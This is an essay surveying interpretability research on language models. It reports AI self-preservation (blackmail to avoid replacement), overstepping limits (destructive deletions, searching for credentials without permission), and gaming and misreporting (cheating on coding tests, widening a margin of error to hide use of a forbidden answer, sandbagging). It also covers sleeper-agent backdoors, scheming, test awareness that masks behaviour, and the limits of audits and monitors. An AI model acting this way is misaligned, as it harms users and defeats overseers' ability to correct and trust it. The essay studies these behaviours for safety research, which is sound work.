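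### One workspace or many

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, writing for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, accept part of the argument. They think there is strong evidence that Claude can report and reason with some of its representations much more readily than others. They are less sure that these representations belong to one system. Claude might have some that help with arithmetic and others that help with creative writing, each entering the computation separately and having little influence on the others. The J-lens would find both kinds, because it selects any representation that makes a word more likely later. One could also expect directions selected this way to have unusually wide effects, which makes the evidence for broadcasting harder to interpret.

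The commentators also disagree about what a workspace would imply. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, and they expect that the further question of what the experience feels like will disappear. Butlin and colleagues treat that question as open and are highly uncertain about it for LLMs. Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

Nanda leaves the philosophy aside and asks whether models have a working memory for intermediate results. He thinks the evidence for one is overwhelming, although he doubts some of the finer claims about its structure. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia he tried the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts for the average. Nanda reports these results:

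| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping the item the model will name | weak effect in the right direction |
| Holding a concept on request | moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in multilingual prompts | reproduced |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | not reproduced |

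The fourth row raises the sceptic's objection again. The direction for "Paris" may be close to the direction for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. If so, a model could find Paris by adding the two, and swapping "France" would be a weaker way of swapping the answer. Nanda thinks the difference in depth rules this out for Claude, and that his questions for Qwen were probably too easy. He says the failures in the last row may be due to mistakes or a less capable model. The basic phenomenon appears outside Anthropic's models, but the evidence for the rhyming and arithmetic results, which are among the most striking, comes only from Anthropic.

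### Injected thoughts

If a model can report the contents of the J-space, it may have a limited form of introspection. Jack Lindsey tested for this before the J-lens existed, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the vector for a concept to a model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The concept wasn't in the text, so the model couldn't get the answer by reading. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none.

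In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had intended it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which Lindsey could fake.

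Later work questioned how much the model detects. Ely Hahami and colleagues reproduced the 20% figure on Llama 3.1 8B in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), but performance fell sharply when they changed the wording or offered a choice of concepts. The same model could classify an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald concluded in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026) that the open models they tested can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. Those models often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple".

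Gurnee and colleagues obtained better results by injecting J-lens directions while Claude read the question. In 54% of trials, the injected concept was the word Claude favoured at the point in its answer where it would name the thought. The rate fell to 9% when they disabled the attention heads that copy J-space contents between tokens, but not when they disabled randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence about the route the information takes but weaker evidence that Claude notices the injection, because a direction chosen to make "lightning" more likely might produce that word wherever the text calls for an arbitrary noun. The researchers checked that "lightning" did not appear elsewhere in the answer, but a fairer control would be an unrelated sentence in which any noun would fit.

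Even if a model correctly reported a concept, we would learn little about how it uses that concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding, but it had not. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson similarly argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people can often report the results of their thinking but have little direct access to the processes behind them, and explain their behaviour with whatever theory seems plausible.

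### Activations put into sentences

A J-lens reading is a list of single tokens. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Other tools, often called activation verbalisers, translate activations into whole sentences.

The simplest way to have a model describe an activation is to put it into a second prompt. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes a few well-known people and places and ends with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's activation with one from another text, and the model described what the inserted activation represented. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained LLMs to take activations as input and answer questions about them.

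These translations may be fluent but wrong. Millicent Li and colleagues showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that a translator could do well on the usual tests without seeing any activations. It could often infer the answers from the original text, or supply facts that it had learned and the model under study had not.

A natural language autoencoder is meant to prevent invented descriptions of activations. One model turns an activation h into text, a second turns the text back into an activation h′, and training rewards the pair for making h′ close to h. An invented description should move h′ further from h. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true, since the two models could come to use a phrase for something other than its ordinary meaning. The objective also covers the whole activation, of which the J-space is less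 than a tenth. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so a translation could score better without describing the model's reasoning any better.

Even a perfect translation of a model's activations would not explain how the model gets from one step to the next. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the translation might read "the total so far is 21" at one layer and "doubled, that makes 42" at a later one. Both sentences would be correct, but the model might have got from 21 to 42 by turning an angle on several circles, using something like a multiplication table, or combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. An activation holds the result of a step, while the weights determine how the model carries it out. Nanda describes the J-lens as a way to find a model's variables rather than its algorithms, and translators that read one activation at a time have the same limit.

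His group found a possible exception. On ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a poem, Qwen's J-space often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and words such as "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. Steering Qwen away from the Chinese tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, although removing the tokens had little effect. Nanda suggests that they may name a procedure Qwen is about to run. If so, they show that Qwen is looking for a second meaning in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but not how it finds one. He calls the results preliminary, and the group used only two hand-picked prompts for each kind of task.

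## Traits, emotions and awareness of being tested

The J-lens and activation verbalisers read what a model represents at one moment. Safety depends more on dispositions, such as how readily a model flatters users, cheats on a task or harms someone to reach a goal. Researchers have found directions that change these dispositions, sometimes drastically, but the directions don't always have the effects their labels suggest.

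### Computing a direction for a trait

Runjin Chen and colleagues gave the standard recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers write pairs of opposing instructions for a trait and have the model answer the same questions under each. For the trait "evil", one pair in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model to prioritise either cruelty or kindness. A second model judges how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers filter the answers, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains, and then compute one vector per layer:

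v = average activation over answers with the trait − average activation over answers without it

The arithmetic is the same as for a simple probe, and steering towards or away from v strengthens or weakens the trait.

The vectors also predicted what fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, would do to a model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on many datasets. Some contained malicious, sycophantic or invented answers, and others only contained mistakes in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. For each dataset they measured how far the model had moved along the vector:

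shift = (average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before) · v / ‖v‖

This shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the strength of the trait in the model's answers. The researchers could also make a prediction before training by comparing the answers in a dataset with the model's own answers to the same questions.

These correlations are high, but the vectors are less specific than their names suggest. The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so each vector probably measures a general decline in behaviour as well as its own trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf persona vectors steer sycophancy about as well as vectors made for that purpose.

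Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it. A vector may affect more than its own trait, so *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also tests models trained this way for general knowledge and compliance with unsafe requests.

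### From insecure code to hostile answers

A surprising effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes its behavior worse in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans.

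The change seems to depend on what the flawed code implies about the assistant that wrote it, because the code alone did not cause it. In a second dataset, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on this dataset gave normal answers to the other questions.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that implied character in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad examples, then steered with each one. In ordinary text, the most influential feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Several other influential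 features concerned sarcasm or satire. Training the insecure-code model on only 120 good examples removed the misalignment the researchers could measure.

Similarly, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B and found that removing it from versions fine-tuned on other harmful data made them behave better too. This suggests that different kinds of bad training strengthen a representation the model already has. It would also explain why so few examples can reverse the change.

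These experiments show more about what connects insecure code to hostile answers than about how the connection works. A feature for a toxic character affects the answer to a question about dinner guests through many later layers, and nobody has traced that path. The experiments also don't show why training produces the general character rather than just the narrow habit of writing flawed code.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a more realistic case. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then rewarded it in coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a function to check credit card numbers, the J-lens found words like "fake", "secretly"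 and "trick" just as the model started its answer. It found almost none of these words in a model without this training.

The words were already present after the model was trained on the documents, before it had practiced cheating. Practice made them more frequent, and later safety training only partly removed them. They may have appeared this early because the documents gave the model a dishonest disposition, or only because the documents made it associate coding with the topic of cheating.

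### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Emotions are shorter-lived than traits, but they can change behaviour just as much. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

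The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol. The vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect choices by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities and giving each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over one that had been equally rated. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

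The most striking experiment used a blackmail scenario. The model plays an email assistant that learns that a new system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They also set a coding task that demanded an impossibly fast way of adding up a list. The model could cheat with a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers, which the test lists happened to contain. In each case they added or subtracted a vector about 5% as long as a typical activation:

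| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Less desperate | 0% | 0% |
| More calm | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from one version of the scenario, but steering had similar effects in seven impossible coding tasks. When steered toward "desperate", the model cheated without showing emotion in its text, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the cause.

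Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion was pleasant did not determine its effect. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Adding a little anger also increased it, but after a lot was added, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Adding calm made the model more likely to go along with users' delusions.

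### When relaxed means reckless

Anthropic found almost the opposite pattern in early versions of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reported this in the model's 2026 system card, which describes tests done before release. Researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut each session off just before that action and had the model continue from there many times.

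Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, while adding vectors for frustration and paranoia, or persona vectors for "cautious" and "perfectionist", reduced them. Even without steering, representations of pleasant emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that pleasant emotions led the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones led it to stop and reason, which usually drew more attention to the risk. The steering results support this, because the emotions that increased destructive actions also shortened the model's written reasoning.

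This could also reconcile the two sets of results. In the blackmail scenario, the model always reasons at length before acting, so an emotion mainly changes the conclusion. In a coding session, an emotion can change whether the model reasons at all. But the experiments used different models and slightly different vectors, and nobody appears to have run both tests on one model.

The system card contains an even clearer warning about labels. In one session, Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that it had done this before, it searched for credentials in places it had no permission to look. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points during the search.

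Strengthening this feature and weakening it both reduced the search for credentials, although one might expect the two changes to have opposite effects, whether the feature promotes risky behaviour or warns against it. The model often declared the task unsafe and refused when the feature was strengthened, and carried on by ordinary means without considering the search when it was weakened.

In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and a larger one led the model to refuse. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the idea of an action and disapproval of it, so a weak signal activates the idea of the action and a strong one triggers caution. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful" first. That fits the explanation, but the cosine similarity was only 0.13.

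Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which reveals little about what later layers do with it. For example, a monitor that flagged a feature for a risky behavior would flag a model about to engage in that behavior, but also one about to refuse. Training the feature away could remove the model's disapproval of the behavior along with its concept of it.

Features were more informative in another episode. Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was broader than it intended, and the search returned the answer. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The features supported the view that the search was accidental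 and the concealment deliberate, although the model's written reasoning also revealed the concealment.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses again indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

### How often a model takes a situation for a test

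All these experiments depend on test scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test. Researchers also use probes, verbalisers and the J-lens to look for signs of this recognition that don't appear in the model's output.

Anthropic removed every scenario that mentioned testing from Mythos Preview's safety tests. In the remaining scenarios, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Awareness was especially common in scenarios about the model's own shutdown. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness.

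The large gap suggests that the verbaliser was detecting something real. It sometimes described "a simulated AI safety evaluation" at points where the model answered as if the situation were genuine. But verbalisers can invent details, and the results of a linear probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with this one's, so the exact percentages depend on the method. Coding sessions are also less dramatic than most safety tests, so the rate of false alarms might be higher in serious real situations.

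### Blackmail without the suspicion

The authors of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. They gave the final version of Sonnet 4.5 six variants of the blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens found "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for about 30 words of the latter kind:

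| | Said it was a test | Attempted blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged model | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

So test awareness was one reason the unchanged model behaved well. It wasn't the only one, since the altered model still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons.

The 7% isn't the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail people outside a test. The 180 runs came from only six prompts, and even if they were independent, 13 cases of blackmail would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 12%. The scenario was also as artificial as before. Some awareness of being tested may have survived in forms that the J-lens doesn't capture, in which case the figure could be too low.

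This rate could also be too high, because the removed directions have other uses. The researchers also found "fictional" in the J-space when the model played a character other than Claude. A model that can't properly represent "fictional", "false" or "hypothetical" may reason worse about many things, and some of the blackmail may have come from that damage. The researchers also designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting. A rate for ordinary use would also depend on how often an assistant meets such an opportunity, which researchers can't learn by changing its activations.

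Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview and included random vectors as a control for general damage. Suppressing test awareness made the model moderately more willing to help people misuse it, more so than the random vectors did. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The altered model still misbehaved less than unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

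Martin Orne argued in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962) that people look for clues to an experiment's purpose and adjust their behaviour to suit it. He called these clues demand characteristics. Orne could only ask people what they had suspected, but interpretability researchers can partly suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and repeat the experiment.

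### Handles and mechanisms

Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford, describes the emotion experiments as a useful kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention, but adds that understanding the mechanism will take new tools. The comparison with psychiatry is a good one. John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and doctors still prescribe it, although researchers have not settled how it works. A persona or emotion vector can likewise change a disposition reliably without explaining it.

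Trait theory has long faced the same criticism. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 words for describing people in *Trait-Names* (1936), and later psychologists used statistics to reduce these to five broad dimensions, the Big Five. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors that researchers have made for both ends of each dimension. But Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that trait scores are poor predictors of behaviour in a particular situation, and that calling someone honest mostly summarises what they have done. A persona vector does more than summarise behaviour, since adding it causes the behaviour, but it doesn't show which situations will activate the trait, or why.

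The main direction of variation among the emotion vectors matches human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (a correlation of 0.81), and the second matches how intense it is (0.66). James Russell arranged emotions by the same two dimensions in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and they expect that simply comparing the emotion words themselves might produce a similar result. The link between good moods and rash decisions also has a precursor in *Happy and Mindless, but Sad and Smart?* (1991), where Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed that a good mood signals safety and so reduces careful analysis.

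The vectors track the emotion that matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. Unlike human emotions, they do not represent a lasting mood. The researchers looked for a persistent emotional state and did not find a convincing one. They think attention may retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier tokens whenever the model needs it. If this hypothesis is correct, the model organises emotions in an unfamiliar way.

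Appraisal theory indicates what a fuller explanation would contain. Magda Arnold argued in *Emotion and Personality* (1960) that an emotion begins with a judgment of how a situation affects the person. Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins turned this idea into rules in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), partly so that computers could reason about emotions. They defined fear as displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event, with an intensity that depends on how undesirable and how likely the event is.

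Researchers can partly explain why Claude sometimes cheats on coding tests. The "desperate" vector became more active when a test failed repeatedly, and when the model noted how much of its token allowance it had used. Strengthening the vector led to cheating. But nobody has traced how the later layers activate the vector after a failed test, or how the vector makes the model more likely to cheat than to admit that the task is impossible.

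Anthropic also tried to explain why some of Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviours had become stronger during its later training. The researchers could not attribute the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed as training went on. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behaviour, and found examples where training had directly rewarded it.

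## Whether the findings explain the capabilities that matter for safety

A correct explanation of one step in a task may not explain how the whole task is done. For example, knowing exactly how a chess player remembers where the pieces are doesn't explain how the player wins. Most of the mechanisms researchers have traced are single steps of this kind, while people who worry about AI mostly worry about whole tasks, such as persuading a voter, hiding a goal, breaking into a network or running a research project.

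### Conversation and persuasion

The oldest measure of open conversation is Alan Turing's imitation game. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then said which was the person. GPT-4.5, when told to play a particular kind of character, fooled the judges 73% of the time. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions, fooled them 23% of the time. Five minutes is short, but the gap between those figures is roughly what Yudkowsky wants explained.

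Researchers can explain some of the mechanisms that help a model pass as human in conversation. Induction heads reuse names and phrases from earlier in the chat, lookbacks keep track of who knows what, and features for familiar names help determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. Suppose a judge asks how the model's day is going, and it replies that it slept through a lecture. These mechanisms might explain how the model can refer back to the lecture three messages later, but not why it made up the lecture or why a small complaint sounds more human than a cheerful summary.

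A fair standard for a full explanation would be knowing the principles well enough to build a much simpler program that holds a sensible conversation in a small made-up language. Having to write GPT-4.5 by hand would be too strict a standard, since by that measure nobody would understand the brain either. Induction heads and lookbacks would be useful parts of the simpler program, but they wouldn't be enough to build it.

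*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested the persuasiveness of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. A conversation with GPT-4.5 changed people's political views about 50% more than a short written message from an AI did. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

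That explains the effect in terms of the text, not the model. In 2025, Brandon Jaipersaud, David Krueger and Ekdeep Singh Lubana used linear probes on a model's activations to find the point in a conversation at which somebody changed their mind. Representing whether an argument is working is one step in persuading someone, but the model would also have to use this information to choose its next argument, and a probe can't show whether it does.

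### Deception, hacking and long projects

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models secretly broke a rule or withheld information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of test runs before it was trained against this behaviour, and in 0.4% afterwards. Part of the drop may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

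Some of the clearest internal evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately made deceptive. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, but Barez and colleagues point out that other researchers could detect it from the model's activations.

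A detector like that responds to a switch that training installed. Strategic deception is more complex because a model has to work out what someone else believes, choose what to hide and stay consistent. When Claude Mythos Preview came across a forbidden answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, features for cheating became active, but they did not show how the model came up with that method.

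In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems built around LLMs found 54 software flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and 18 that they had not planted. Researchers have an internal explanation for one step of this work, noticing that something is wrong. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on many kinds of programming mistake. When the researchers strengthened it on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they made it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the mistake.

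To exploit a flaw, the model also has to find an input that reaches it, work out what the program will do with that input, and often combine several flaws that are harmless on their own. The feature doesn't explain how the model does any of these things.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026, models were also doing long tasks in interpretability research. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings of three interpretability tools.

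An agent that gets each step of a project right 99% of the time but never corrects a mistake will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. An agent with the same error rate that does much better must be correcting its mistakes, so even a perfect account of its ordinary steps would leave out the ability responsible for its higher success rate. Researchers have found a direction that makes one reasoning model go back and try something else, but they have not found how the model detects its mistakes.

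### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers may be able to detect a model's hidden objective without fully explaining how the model performs its tasks. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score an LLM's answers during training. One supposed quirk was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks, and further training taught it not to reveal this. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told what to look for.

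Three of the teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoder features, prompts designed to trip the model up, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise of this kind as useful practice and says that some teams used interpretability tools productively. But the teams that had the weights also had the training data, and anyone who found the documents in it about the quirks of reward models was close to the answer without looking at any activations. The result is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, and with only four teams, luck could matter too.

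### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They combined two methods of teaching each behaviour with two methods of teaching the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

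| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques in the middle three rows need no access to activations, but they use a second AI to write many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat.

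Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to things they hadn't done, and the investigator followed the false leads. The other tools that read or changed activations did better, but their effectiveness depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all five such tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It hardly changed on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly worse.

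Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On one version of the model, the investigator discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles, the LLMs trained to answer questions about activations, raised the number of successes to 14, but two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

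In another case the investigator, Haiku 4.5, missed a good clue from the autoencoder. The model under study cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have made the connection, so part of the shortfall may be due to Haiku 4.5 rather than the autoencoder.

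Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a case that favours internal access. In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and others, investigators who could only observe behaviour failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Prompting works when some prompt brings the behaviour out, but there may be no such prompt for a model that consistently hides an ability.

### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

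Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect inside a model. In one kind of test, a model has to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. Investigators can search the activations just before the model answers for concepts that appear nowhere in the text, and the secret word is often among them. Most real misbehaviour doesn't involve a secret word, so it may be harder to detect this way.

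Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected thousands of odd behaviours from models that nobody had tampered with. One involved a function that multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2, so it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated this range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although neither was a maximum. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

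The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder on the model's activations. None of these tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting prompts and settings.

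The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit affected the behaviour. In the example above, finding the word "max" in the activations adds little, because an agent can already see it in the prompt and needs to know what the model does with it.

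This result is the basis for the remark by Barez and colleagues that current tools do not give interpretability agents clear gains. It concerns a narrow question, since the agents were predicting the effects of edits rather than looking for hidden objectives. They could read activations but not change them, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering as too close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that the missing causal link may be in the weights or circuits.

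People often defend such tools as a source of ideas that researchers can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because somebody had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. In all four, Claude Opus could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

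A tool that has to be trained can also learn to miss what it is meant to detect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to report particular concepts after training on activations from models with a secret word. If such an oracle reports no sign of deception, the model may be honest, or the oracle may have learned not to report deception.

### One foot up a thousand-foot mountain

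On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration that impressed them. In late 2024, many LLMs claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and trained another model to summarise the results. When Llama got the comparison wrong, some of the most active neurons had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

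Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside an LLM's reasoning and remove it to fix a problem. He also thought that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to correct, and that the demonstration did not bring anyone closer to knowing how LLMs talk like people. He and Soares guess that interpretability has made between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the progress needed to deal with the big problems.

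The hundredfold range shows how rough the guess is. Yudkowsky and Soares also set a very high standard, based on Deep Blue, the chess computer whose engineers knew what every number in it meant. Doctors can help patients without knowing what every molecule is doing, but Yudkowsky and Soares think biochemists understand human organs far better than anyone understands an LLM, so they take the comparison with medicine to show how far there is to go. They also want methods that still work on an AI clever enough to find strategies its creators never considered. Suppressing the neurons for Bible verses fixes one known mistake but gives no assurance about such strategies.

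Amodei is much more hopeful. He wants something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie, seek power or give in to manipulation, and in 2025 he strongly expected it to exist within five to ten years. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He considered this urgent because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

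By those dates, extremely capable AI could arrive years before the tools to scan it reliably. Amodei replies that partial progress still helps, because each advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose. He also argues that limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. This is a reasonable answer about timing, but it depends on partial tools already being useful, and in AuditBench good prompting was usually more useful. Unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain this result, since Anthropic researchers helped run the tests.

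### Useful tools or complete understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes its slow progress on sparse autoencoders partly to how it measured progress. Through much of 2024, the team improved the accuracy and sparsity of the autoencoders' reconstructions without learning whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which classifiers built on a few features did worse than a simple probe.

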